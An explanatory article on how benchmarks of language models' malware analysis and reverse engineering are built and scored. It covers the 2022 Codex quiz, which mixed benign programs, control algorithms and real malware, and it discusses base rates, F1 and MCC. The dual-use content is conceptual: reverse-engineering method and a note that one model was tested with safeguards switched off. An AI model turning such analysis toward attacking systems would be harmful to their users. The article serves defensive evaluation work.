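# Why tests of language models' malware-analysis skill mix harmless programs, control-system algorithms and real malware

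## What is a language model asked to do when it analyses a program?

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does and how, usually without the source code its author wrote. Security analysts do this slowly, by hand, with specialised tools. Since about 2022, researchers have tested whether large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text in response to a prompt) can take over some of the work. The test sets look odd to outsiders because a single one may include a tool that lists the files in a folder, an algorithm that keeps a motor at a steady speed, and real malware. Malware is software written to harm a system or its users, or to act against their wishes.

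Reverse engineering usually means identifying a system's parts and how they relate, then representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. This definition comes from a 1990 paper by Chikofsky and Cross, which clarifies that reverse engineering means examining a system without changing it or building a new one. *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022) repeats both the definition and the clarification. It was one of the first studies to test language models on reverse engineering.

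Analysts usually have to work without source code because malware authors distribute their programs as binaries, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Most makers of commercial applications and of firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, do the same. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited come from vendors that release no source code. It also cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, too many for any team of people to read even if most are variants of one another.

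### One function, three times over

Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, follow one tiny, harmless function through the whole process. It comes from an open-source library for internet calls, and in the C programming language its body is a single line:

`return rs ? rs->enc.ssrc : 0;`

The function returns a number stored in the socket `rs` if the socket exists, and zero otherwise. According to a comment above the code, the stored number is the "synchronizing source", which identifies one sender in an audio or video stream.

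A processor cannot run that text, so a chain of tools, described in *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024), has to translate it. A preprocessor deletes the comments and expands any abbreviations. The compiler proper turns the rest into assembly language, a listing of the processor's elementary instructions. An assembler converts the listing into ones and zeros, and a linker connects the calls between functions and produces a file that runs. The comment is therefore lost before any translation begins. The name `rs` and the description of the socket's layout are lost next, since the processor needs only an address and a distance from it. The function's name remains for now in the symbol table, a part of the file that records the name, type and location of each function.

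A decompiler turns a binary back into approximate source code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. Its output follows the conventions of C but will not compile. They then stripped the binary (removed its symbol table) and decompiled it again.

| | C source | Decompiled | Stripped, then decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | gives purpose, argument and result | none | none |
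| Function name | `rtp_sess_ssrc` | `rtp_sess_ssrc` | `FUN_00100d30` |
| Argument | `rs`, a pointer to a socket structure | `param_1`, a plain integer | `param_1`, a plain integer |
| Value fetched | the field `enc.ssrc` | whatever lies four bytes past `param_1` | whatever lies four bytes past `param_1` |
| Logic | one-line choice | `if` and `else`, with an extra variable | `if` and `else`, with an extra variable |

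The logic survives all of this intact. Al-Kaswan and colleagues borrow a distinction between code's algorithmic channel, which specifies what the machine does, and its natural-language channel, which explains to people what the code is for. Compilation keeps the algorithmic channel but discards most of the natural-language one. Someone looking at the last column can say that the function reads a number at an offset and returns it, but they would have to work out from the rest of the program that the number identifies a caller's audio stream.

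GNU `strip`, the standard Linux tool for stripping programs, can remove every symbol or only the debugging symbols with one command, according to its manual page, *strip(1)*. Ordinary software companies strip their products to save space and protect their designs, and *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes the practice as common and standard, so a stripped file is no sign of malice. The replacement name `FUN_00100d30` records only the function's address.

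A developer can instead compile with debugging information, which maps machine code back to source lines, variable names and types. *STRIDE* (2024) shows the same function decompiled with and without this information by Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler. With it, the output closely resembles the original source. Decompiled code therefore varies widely in difficulty, and a model's score on it means little without knowing what information the binary retained.

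Lost types are easier to recover than lost names. As *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) explains, a variable's size in memory rules out many candidate types. A stripped file contains no trace of the variable's name, so the best anyone can do is guess it from the names that programmers chose in similar code.

Ghidra recovers longer functions less faithfully than this one. In an example from Tan and colleagues, it turns one loop nested inside another into a different and less intuitive pair of loops, and it turns `num[i]`, the *i*-th item in a list, into a calculation on memory addresses. Sometimes the output is wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Zou and colleagues, whose checking tool flagged 4,515 incorrectly decompiled functions among roughly 93,000 from Ghidra, or about one in twenty.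 Even a model that reads such a function perfectly will describe the original program wrongly.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of functions and scored them from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the original programmers' descriptions. The model scored 60.83 on source code, 58.82 on decompiled code, and 44.21 on decompiled code in which placeholders replaced the remaining names. Decompiling therefore lowered the score by about two points, and removing the names lowered it by nearly fifteen more. The measure probably exaggerates the effect of the names, since a function's name often contains words that its description uses. However, the researchers removed the names after decompiling, so the decompiler, Ghidra, could still use them. The model did poorly on binaries that were stripped before decompiling.

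### Reading a program and running it

Everything described so far is static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program and observes what it does. The analyst may use a debugger, which can pause the program between instructions; a tracer, which logs the program's requests to the operating system; or a sandbox, an isolated computer that records whatever the program does to it.

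Analysts use both static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs it, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Static analysis can in principle reach every branch of a program, but it struggles with jumps whose destinations are calculated as the program runs. It also reveals little of a packed program, whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until the program unpacks itself in memory. Running the program helps with both problems. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes decompilers that execute a program to find out where such jumps lead, and a system named Revenge that combines a debugger with a decompiler so that analysts can reconstruct malware piece by piece.

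But running a program shows only what it does during that run. One of the toy programs that Pearce and colleagues wrote for their study waits for a message naming a folder and then deletes the files in it. In a sandbox where nobody sends that message, the program would only open a network port and wait, so it would look harmless, even though anyone who reads the code can find the deletion.

### Three kinds of test

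The simplest way to test a language model is to paste code into a prompt and ask about it. Pearce and colleagues gave the model a whole program, a divider, then a question, such as what the code is for or whether it is true that it deletes files. They did any compiling and decompiling beforehand, and nothing runs while the model answers. This format takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the program has to fit in the prompt, and the model they used could take in only 4,098 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 48 peer-reviewed papers, lists the familiar problems with this approach, which are answers that change with the wording of the question, contradict each other or are made up.

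A second format replaces the code with a record of its behaviour. For *CyberSOCEval*, a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran public samples of Windows malware in a sandbox and saved reports listing the processes each sample started, the files it left behind and other traces. The model receives a report and a multiple-choice question with up to ten options, and it earns credit only if it chooses every correct option and no incorrect ones. A language model drafted the 609 questions, and human experts checked and edited each one. Because the malware runs before the test begins and the model sees only the report, it cannot find any behaviour that the sandbox run did not trigger.

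In the third format the model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal. This is the only one of the three formats in which the model can run the target program itself. SRE-Bench, built by Spence and colleagues, puts a binary in an isolated container with Ghidra, a debugger, tracers and other standard tools. In the benchmark's public runs, an agent has up to 500 steps and six hours. It chooses which functions to decompile and what to run, and it gets no feedback on its score along the way. For the malware portion, the researchers wrote synthetic specimens that behave maliciously without causing real harm. The agent has to undo a specimen's effects while leaving the user's own data untouched, and a sandboxed grader then checks the result.

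A language model can analyse a program without running it. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), agents commonly perform static analysis on code decompiled with widely used tools such as Ghidra or IDA Pro. An agent that has only a decompiler never executes the program it studies. Judging the risk of a particular test therefore requires checking which tools the agent has.

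Scores from the three formats are not interchangeable. A real binary contains hundreds of functions, and a person who pastes one into a prompt has already decided which one matters. An agent has to make that decision itself, and it may run out of steps before finding a central function that it would have explained correctly if shown. A model that reads sandbox reports well may be very poor at reading decompiled code, or the reverse.

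### Who gains from the answer

An analyst or a model that accurately describes a malicious program might report which files it alters, how it restarts itself after a reboot, and which server it contacts. A person cleaning an infected computer needs that information to remove the program and check that nothing remains. Someone who had found a copy of the program and wanted to use it could learn from the same information what it does and what it depends on. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes, regardless of who asks for it. Pearce and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, when they wrote that analysts look for information in software in order "to exploit or repair".

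Understanding a program, finding a flaw in it and exploiting that flaw are different tasks, and a model could do well at the first and badly at the other two. To understand the small function from the call library, a model has to work out that it returns a stream's identifier, or zero if there is no socket. Looking for a flaw involves further checks, such as whether another part of the program could pass the function a socket that has already closed, making it read memory it shouldn't. Most such checks find nothing. If one did reveal a flaw, an attacker would still need further skills to construct an input that reaches the flaw and exploits it.

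Spence and colleagues left exploit-writing out of SRE-Bench for this reason, arguing that a combined score would make two abilities hard to tell apart. Their results give some support to the idea that a model can be good at one security skill and weak at another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which they describe as strong at security work on source code, each fully solved fewer than a third of the binaries for which they produced a gradable result, although the newer GPT-6 Astra solved most of its own. That comparison is between working with source code and working without it, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model that understands a binary could also attack it. An analyst has to know what a binary does before reasoning about its weaknesses. A poor score on understanding is therefore mildly reassuring about the other two skills, at least where no source code is available, though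 a good score doesn't show whether a model has them.

This makes the mixture of programs harder to explain. A file lister has no harm to uncover. A motor controller, such as the PID controllers (a common control algorithm) in the 2022 study, comes down to a few lines of arithmetic, and the useful answer is a formula with its constants. For a backdoor, which lets an outsider into a computer past the normal login, the useful answer explains how the backdoor gets in and how to keep it out. A single average over such different answers is hard to interpret. Yet all of these programs, once stripped, show the analyst placeholder names like `FUN_00100d30` and `param_1`, and the analyst often does not know in advance which kind of program it is. The central questions are whether that justifies testing a model on all of them together, and what each kind of program shows about the model that the others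 do not.

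## How was the 2022 mixed test set built, and what did it find?

In a study published in February 2022, Pearce and colleagues tested one model, Codex, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on public source code. Codex could already explain short pieces of ordinary source code, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could still do so after the code had been compiled and decompiled. They asked it about a program's purpose and capabilities, and about important names and values in the code.

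### Nineteen programs

The test set contained nineteen programs.

| Class | Programs | Origin | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small security-related programs | 8 | The researchers | The researchers' knowledge of their own code |
| Algorithms usable in control systems | 6 | The researchers | The researchers' knowledge of their own code |
| Linux malware, each in a single source file | 5 | The vx-underground collection | For capabilities, an automatic labelling tool |

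Some of the first eight are only loosely "security-related." One computes an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint that people use to check whether two files are identical. Another lists the contents of a directory. A security analyst might well come across either, but so might any other computer user. The control-system class includes a PID controller and other numerical routines, which are harmless and consist mostly of arithmetic.

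The malware came from vx-underground, a website that collects it. The Record's *How vx-underground is building a hacker's dream library*, an interview with the site's founder, dates the launch to 2019 and repeats the site's claim to be the largest collection of malware source code, samples and papers on the internet. The source code was the most useful part for this study because it let the researchers compile the malware themselves, show Codex the same program before and after decompilation, and check Codex's explanations against what the malware's author wrote.

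Pearce and colleagues explain the selection briefly and in practical terms, presenting the programs as examples of the software that reverse engineers deal with. They don't argue that the mixture is needed because the skill is dual-use, or that a model's performance on harmless code should serve as a check on its performance on malware, though later readers can read such arguments into the design.

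We can infer two further advantages of the mixture. The researchers know for certain what the programs they wrote do, but those programs are artificial, whereas real malware is realistic but its correct answers are less certain. Using both partly offsets these weaknesses. The mixture also keeps the format constant while the purpose of the programs changes, so in principle one could test whether a model that copes with a directory lister also copes with malware. The study could not support that comparison very well, because the malware differed from the other programs in more than its purpose.

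### From template to answer key

To test Codex on many variants of a program without writing each one by hand, the researchers used templates, which are programs with blanks in place of certain names and values. A script fills the blanks at random. For a program that listens on a network port, one copy might use port 4100 and call its main variable `apple`, while another might use port 7350 and call the variable `ladder`. Because the script chooses what goes in the blanks, it can write the correct answer at the same time as the program.

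Randomising the values makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling typical code. A model trained on thousands of small network programs might often get a port number right by guessing a popular one. When the number is arbitrary, the model has to find it in the code.

The researchers then compiled the programs and ran them through Ghidra. This process preserves values the program needs, such as a port number, though they may appear in another notation. It discards variable names such as `ladder`, just as it discarded `rs` in the function from the call library. A question about a value therefore tests whether the model can read the code, but the code may no longer contain the answer to a question about a name.

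### Labelling the malware

The researchers hadn't written the malware, so they needed another way to establish what it could do. They used Mandiant's *capa*, a free tool that identifies an executable file's capabilities by matching the file against rules written by expert reverse engineers. Each rule is a logical combination of features that a human analyst would recognise, such as a call to a particular operating-system function, a telltale constant, or a piece of text inside the file. For example, the number `0x100000001b3` is used in a hashing method called FNV, so its presence suggests that the program computes FNV hashes.

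Ballenthin and Raabe (2020) launched the tool in the post *capa* as a way for analysts to record behaviours they had seen in malware and share them with less experienced colleagues. It was meant for triage, the quick sorting of unknown files to decide which deserve attention, and using it to grade a test is more demanding. FLARE, the Mandiant team behind the tool, claims only that it reports what it "thinks the program can do", for example that a file might be a backdoor, might be able to install services, or might communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The backdoor label is less certain than the HTTP one, because it is a judgement about what the code is for, while the use of HTTP is close to a plain fact about the code.

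An answer key made this way can include behaviours a program lacks and omit ones it has. A program may match a rule because it contains the features listed there, even if it never uses them together. If no expert has written a rule for some behaviour, or the malware achieves it in an unusual way, the tool will miss it, and a model that correctly reports the behaviour loses a mark. Such omissions may have been a worse problem for Linux malware, because the tool had only recently begun to handle it. *Inspect the capabilities of ELF binaries with this open source tool*, a guide published in October 2021, four months before the study, says that version 3 or later is needed to analyse ELF files, the format of Linux programs.

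Could these errors have hidden a good performance? Let *s* be the share of questions that the model really answers correctly and *e* the share of wrong entries in the key. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured score is

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*.

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and a model that guesses would still score 50%. Errors in the key move every score towards 50% but not past it. They would make a good model look mediocre, but only an extremely bad key would make it look no better than guessing.

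### The program that deletes files

Before running the large quiz, Pearce and colleagues asked Codex open-ended questions and read the replies. Their worked example uses `delete_listen`, the file-deleting toy program, and has 24 numbered questions.

When asked about the purpose of the decompiled version, Codex at one point produced the answer "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine". This mistake is understandable because the program, like many backdoors, opens a network port and accepts instructions from anyone who connects. However, it offers no login and no way to run other commands. The person connecting can only name a folder and have its files deleted. Nothing in the code suggests the word "victim" either. The word is common in articles about malware, and Codex may have completed a familiar kind of sentence after detecting a few suspicious features.

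An analyst who believed the answer would search the computer for signs of an intruder when they should be finding out which files were gone and whether a backup existed.

The example also shows why the researchers wanted another format for the main experiment. Two graders could reasonably disagree about whether "backdoor" is entirely wrong or deserves partial credit because a remote party does control the program, and no team could settle such questions for many thousands of answers. A true/false quiz avoids the problem because a computer can mark it, but it only tests statements that somebody thought to write down. A true/false question about whether the program deletes files also suggests the idea of deletion, which Codex would have had to find for itself in the open question.

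### Why each question came in two forms

Pearce and colleagues asked each true/false question in a positive and a negative form. For a program that deletes files, a model has to mark "this program deletes files" as true and "this program does not delete files" as false to get both right.

If most of the statements in a true/false quiz were true, a model that tended to agree would score well without reading anything. Pairing every statement with its opposite prevents this, because a model that always answers "true" or always answers "false" then gets exactly half the marks. Random guessing gets about half on any true/false quiz, with or without the pairing.

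The same point can be put as a formula. Let *t* be the share of true statements that the model calls true, and *f* the share of false statements that it also calls true. There are equally many of each, so

score = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

A tendency to agree raises *t* and *f* together and cancels out, so only the gap between them affects the score. A score of 50% means that the model calls false statements true as often as true ones, so its answers over the whole quiz give no information about which statements are true.

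A model might understand the code but overlook the word "not" in a question. It would then answer "true" to both forms of a question about deletion, get one right and one wrong, and score 50%, the same as a model that understood nothing. A chance-level score on a paired quiz therefore shows that the answers are useless to the person asking, but not whether the model misread the program or the question.

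### The results

The study reports four sets of questions. The researchers used the first, a tuning set, to decide how to query the model. The main quiz covered the fourteen programs they had written, the malware quiz covered the other five, and the fourth set used randomised code.

| Question set | Correct | Asked | Score | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 28,630 | 51,840 | 55.23% | +5.23 points |
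| Main true/false quiz | 25,048 | 50,400 | 49.70% | −0.30 points |
| Malware | 2,036 | 4,320 | 47.13% | −2.87 points |
| Randomised code | 17,040 | 29,700 | 57.37% | +7.37 points |
| **Total** | **72,754** | **136,260** | **53.39%** | **+3.39 points** |

Codex did as well as random guessing on the main quiz. On the malware quiz it scored 2.87 percentage points below 50%, but the shortfall probably means little because the answers were not independent. The result charts suggest that Codex answered each main-quiz question ten times, and repeated answers to the same question about the same code tend to be right or wrong together. If the malware quiz also used ten answers per question, and all ten always agreed, its 4,320 answers would amount to only 432 separate trials. Luck alone would then typically move the score by about 2.4 points in either direction, so a shortfall of 2.87 would be unremarkable,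 whereas it would be very unlikely with 4,320 independent guesses. Both results can fairly be called chance-level.

The 57.37% score on randomised code, by contrast, is far outside what luck would produce, even if the number of answers is divided by ten. But the effect is small. A model that could reliably answer 15% of the questions and flipped a coin for the rest would get about the same score. For the overall score of 53.39%, the equivalent figure is about 7%.

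The study reports 50,400 answers, but the charts for its main quiz account for only half that many. They show fourteen programs in five versions each, with 36 questions and ten answers per question, or 25,200 answers in total. The paper does not explain the difference. If it comes only from how the researchers counted, the percentage stays the same.

Pearce and colleagues view their results more favourably than these figures suggest. The abstract gives only the total, 72,754 correct answers out of 136,260, and they conclude that language models are promising but not yet ready for "zero-shot" reverse engineering, in which the model gets no worked examples and no special training for the task. The evidence that the models aren't ready is good, but the claim that they are promising rests on a total that combines different kinds of results. More than a third of the answers come from tuning, where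 researchers try out settings they may later reject. Without the tuning set, the score falls to 52.27%, and the score for the main and malware quizzes together is 49.50%.

The results could still be called "promising", because a model can average 50% by getting some questions reliably right and others reliably wrong, as well as by guessing. The researchers broke their results down by program, code version and question, and a model that consistently handled one kind of question would be worth developing further. But it would have been little help to an analyst in 2022, who would have needed an answer key for the program being analyzed to know which of Codex's answers to trust, and with that key would not have needed the model.

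### Did it matter that the malware was public?

The fourteen programs that the researchers wrote were new, so their text could not have been in Codex's training data. The source code for the five malware programs was on a public website, and Codex was trained on public code, so it could have seen them, though the study does not establish that it did.

Codex scored lower on the malware than on the other programs. This is weak evidence that it was not simply reciting memorized facts about the malware, or at least that whatever it had memorized did not help it answer these questions. If memorization had helped much, the malware score would probably have been the higher one. The evidence is weak because, unlike the other programs, the malware came from different authors, was written for actual use, and had an answer key that relied on an automatic tool. Any of these differences could have lowered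 the score and hidden a benefit from memorization. Separating these effects would require new malware-like programs written by the researchers, or old public utilities labelled with the same tool, and the test set had neither as a separate class.

New code also gives only partial protection. Nobody had published the researchers' own MD5 hasher, but MD5 is a standard algorithm with distinctive constants and many public versions. A model that recognises those constants can name the program's purpose without following its steps. Spence and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in a reverse-engineering test, since even a rough idea of what a program is guides the reading of everything in it. They therefore chose to write all their programs from scratch rather than make small changes to open-source projects. Human analysts recognise constants too, and the rules in Mandiant's tool depend on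 it, so identifying MD5 at a glance is a real skill, but an analyst needs a different one for a program unlike any they have seen.

### How far the results reach

The study tested only Codex, so readers cannot tell from the scores which limits are specific to Codex and which apply to language models in general. Every program was written in C, but malware authors also use other languages, such as Go and Rust, whose binaries look quite different when decompiled.

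Length is the more serious restriction. Codex's limit of about 4,000 tokens left room for a few hundred lines of C at most. Spence and colleagues, whose 2026 programs average 16,916 lines, argue that ability measured on toy programs does not carry over to large ones, because the possible interactions between parts multiply as a program grows. The 2022 programs were short enough for Codex to read all at once, which worked in its favour, but it still performed at chance. There is no reason to think it would have done better on longer programs. A high score on the short programs would have been much harder to interpret, because it might not have carried over to large ones.

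### A second attempt with GPT-4

Two years later, Pordanesh and Tan ran a similar experiment with a stronger model in *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering* (2024). They also used both harmless programs and malware, but in separate phases. The first phase tested basic code interpretation on 70 simple C programs, and the second tested malware analysis on the source code of 15 malicious programs. GPT-4 was good at explaining generally what code did, but less consistent on detailed technical and security questions.

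The study also included 120 yes/no questions, of which GPT-4 got 89 right (74%). This is much higher than Codex's score, but the two figures measure different things. Pearce and colleagues marked Codex against answers they had established separately. Pordanesh and Tan checked whether GPT-4's answers about the decompiled code matched its own answers about the original source code, which they took as correct.

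The test therefore measured consistency. An answer counted as right if GPT-4 misunderstood the source code and the decompiled version in the same way, and as wrong if it misread the source code but read the decompiled version correctly. This is a reasonable way to find out how much decompilation affects the model's answers, and nobody has to label the malware by hand or trust a tool to do it. But it cannot show how often the model was right about the programs.

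The significance of 74% agreement also depends on how often answers would match by chance. If a model said "yes" to 80% of the questions regardless of the code, two unrelated sets of its answers would match 68% of the time (64% both "yes" and 4% both "no"), so 74% would be a modest result. If its answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% would mean much more.

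Models have improved greatly since both studies. In 2026 tests that Spence and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2% of a set of far larger binaries in at least one of four attempts, with safeguards switched off and no limit on spending.

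## Why include harmless programs?

A model that labelled every program malicious would score 100% on a test made up only of malware. Including harmless programs lowers that score, because the model would get every one of them wrong. Pearce and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their true/false quiz by pairing each statement with its opposite, so that always agreeing earned half marks.

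### Precision, recall and the Matthews coefficient

A yes/no verdict on a program has four possible outcomes.

| | Model answers "malicious" | Model answers "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is malware** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **The program is benign** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A refusal fits none of the four, so researchers have to decide how to count it. From the number of programs in each cell they calculate three rates:

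recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of the malware that a model catches, and precision is the share of the files it flags that are malware. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that decompiles a file, examines its functions and decides whether it is malicious. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, the agent had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26. About nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it missed roughly three quarters of the malware. The two measures are easy to confuse. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the agent had correctly classified nearly nine in ten of the malicious files, which would be a recall of about 0.9.

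Many studies combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

True negatives appear nowhere in this formula, so a model gets no direct credit for clearing harmless programs. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. If a model gives every program the same verdict, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually record the result as 0.

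### One detector, four collections

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign programs. Its precision depends on the base rate, the share of programs in the collection that are malicious. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Malicious programs in the collection | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
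| 230 of 255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0.78 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| 370 of 4,070 | 65.5% | 77.6% | 0.76 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 0.13 |

The detector is equally good in every row. The last row has 999 benign programs and one piece of malware, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms. An analyst would have to work through more than 50 alarms, on average, to find a real one.

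The precision of 0.89 that Microsoft reported for its agent depends on the share of test files that were malicious. Together, the agent's precision, recall and 4% false positive rate imply that more than half of the nearly 4,000 files were malicious. If one file in a thousand were malicious, the same agent's precision would be below 1%.

The F1 score overstates a detector's performance most when malware is in the majority. In the first row, a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 94.8%, close to the detector's 97.2%, but an MCC of 0. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) reports a real example, though with conventional classifiers rather than language models. On 269 malicious and 109 benign samples, a combination of three classifiers reached an F1 of 0.96 and an MCC of 0.86. Despite its high F1, it wrongly flagged about one in seven benign samples (16 of 109, calculated from the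 published rates).

*SkillGate* (2026), a study of malicious instruction files for coding agents, reports the MCC for the opposite imbalance, where 150 of 1,650 files are malicious. It warns that a tool with many false positives can still have a reasonable-looking F1. That seems less of a risk at this ratio, since F1 and the MCC are nearly equal in the third row of the table, which has the same share of malware.

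The MCC also changes with the mixture, so it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the mixture, and anyone who knows both can work out the precision for their own collection. A malware-only test can measure recall but not the false positive rate.

### Mostly malware: the Android study

The first three rows of the table match the mixtures in real studies of language models. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, used 230 malicious Android apps from 56 malware families and 25 benign ones. They studied auditing, in which an analyst reviews a detector's alarm and either confirms and explains it or dismisses it. The benign apps stood in for false alarms. All 25 were released after July 2024, because detectors trained on older data tend to misjudge new software.

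An app's code is too long for most models to read whole, so the researchers first discarded the functions that the app could never reach. The model being tested then summarised each remaining function, taking into account the functions it calls and those that call it, and rated how sensitive the function was. The model used the summaries of up to 300 of the most sensitive functions to write a report that listed evidence, the behaviours it supported and a verdict. The researchers compared the reports on malware with 62 reports by security companies.

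The seven models upheld between 78% and 98% of the correct malware verdicts but dismissed only 36% to 88% of the false alarms. GPT-4o-mini dismissed the fewest, 9 of 25. Its precision would still be about 93% because there were so few benign apps, and its F1 would be about the same as that of a model that flagged every app. Zheng and colleagues avoided these misleading scores by reporting the two rates separately.

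Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, dismissing 22 of the 25 false alarms while upholding about 90% of the malware verdicts. With so few apps, its true dismissal rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. Some of the other percentages imply that only 22 to 24 apps received a score.

The researchers justify a benign share of about 10% by pointing to the false positive rates of leading detectors. But a detector's false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags, which can differ greatly from the share of its alarms that are false. The detector in the worked example flags 5% of benign programs however common malware is, yet 98% of its alarms are false when one program in a thousand is malicious. Real auditors may therefore see a far higher proportion of false alarms than this test set contains.

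The models' verdicts were also much more accurate than the evidence they gave for them. When Zheng and colleagues checked each model's description of an app's actions, the data involved and the target, the best F1 score was 30%. The best F1 score for sorting the malware into six categories, such as spyware and ransomware, was 33%.

### Half and half: the balanced set

Meymani, Jelodar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models*, randomly chose 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious source code samples from a much larger dataset. They used equal numbers so that a model couldn't get a high accuracy by favouring the more common class. They tested five models with one to eight billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and got better results by asking for a verdict directly than by attaching a classifier to the model's output.

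Three of the models differed widely in their patterns of error when asked directly. The last column applies each model's error rates to a collection in which one program in a thousand is malicious.

| Model | Malware caught | Benign code cleared | Accuracy | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.3B | 94% | 14% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 91% | 81% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 98% | 82% | 3.2% |

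On a malware-only test, DeepSeek-1.3B would look like the best of the three models because it flags nearly everything. On the balanced set, Phi-4-mini is the most accurate. Where malware is rare, someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer Mistral-7B, even though it misses a third of the malware, because Phi-4-mini would produce more than nine times as many false alarms. A balanced set is a fair way to compare models, but the ranking may not hold in actual use.

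### Mostly harmless: the Python study

For *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) collected 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages of the kind developers download from the Python Package Index, a public library of reusable code. They estimate that the index has about 73 benign packages for each malicious one, but they used a ratio of ten to one because of the cost. At 73 to one, the detector from the worked example would have a precision of about 21%.

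Even a ratio of ten benign packages to one malicious package was too expensive for the full experiment, which covered 13 models, five ways of writing the prompt and up to three settings for the randomness of the answers. The detection test therefore used a sample of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, with one file from each. The models missed more than half of the malware (recall below 0.5) in only 1.6% of the configurations, but in 51% of them, most of the packages they flagged were benign (precision below 0.5).

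Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for the weakest model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, and they depended heavily on the prompt. The average was 0.74 without worked examples in the prompt and 0.23 with a few. Flagging every file in this sample would score about 0.18 by the F1 formula (the study gives 0.14), so most of the models did little better than that when given examples. One model's score went from 0.00 to 1.00 under the same prompting method when the randomness setting changed.

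The sample is too small for fine comparisons. With only ten malicious files, one miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. A model that catches all ten and raises no false alarms on the 93 non-malicious files scores a perfect 1.00, but its true false positive rate could still be a few per cent. If non-malicious files outnumbered malicious ones 73 to one, a 3% false positive rate would reduce that model's precision to about 31%.

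### Harmless programs that do what malware does

Some harmless programs are much harder to tell apart from malware than others. A driver, the software an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, runs with the highest privileges and can alter the system's own memory. A rootkit, malware that hides deep in the system, does this too. Remote-administration tools let a technician see another computer's screen and run commands on it, as a backdoor does for an intruder. An encryption utility replaces the readable files in a folder with unreadable ones, and so does ransomware.

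Often no single function distinguishes a harmless program from a malicious one. The difference may be whether the computer's owner agreed to the installation or who holds the key to the encrypted files, and code doesn't always contain that information. Microsoft notes that both legitimate and malicious software use protections against reverse engineering. It also says that no automatic check can settle whether a program is malware, so the final standard is expert judgement.

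Microsoft's easier test of its agent used only Windows drivers. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The agent caught 83% of the malicious drivers and flagged 2% of the benign ones as malicious. Benign drivers also perform low-level operations, so the agent could not have done this well just by treating those operations as suspicious.

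In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (January 2026), Chawla and Prasad also deliberately chose benign programs that resemble malware. They decompiled Windows programs with Ghidra and asked models for a true/false verdict on the resulting code. Their older set dates from 2017 and contains backdoors and ordinary legitimate software. Many of its files were too long for the models once decompiled (one 187-kilobyte backdoor became about 2.5 megabytes of text), and the number that fitted varied by model. Their newer set has 120 malware samples from 2025, from 49 families, and 28 benign system drivers and low-level utilities.

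| Model | Samples | Malware caught | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2017 | 204 of 240 (85%) | 260 of 330 (79%) |
| Codestral | 2017 | 169 of 234 (72%) | 104 of 169 (62%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2017 | 177 of 240 (74%) | 144 of 308 (47%) |
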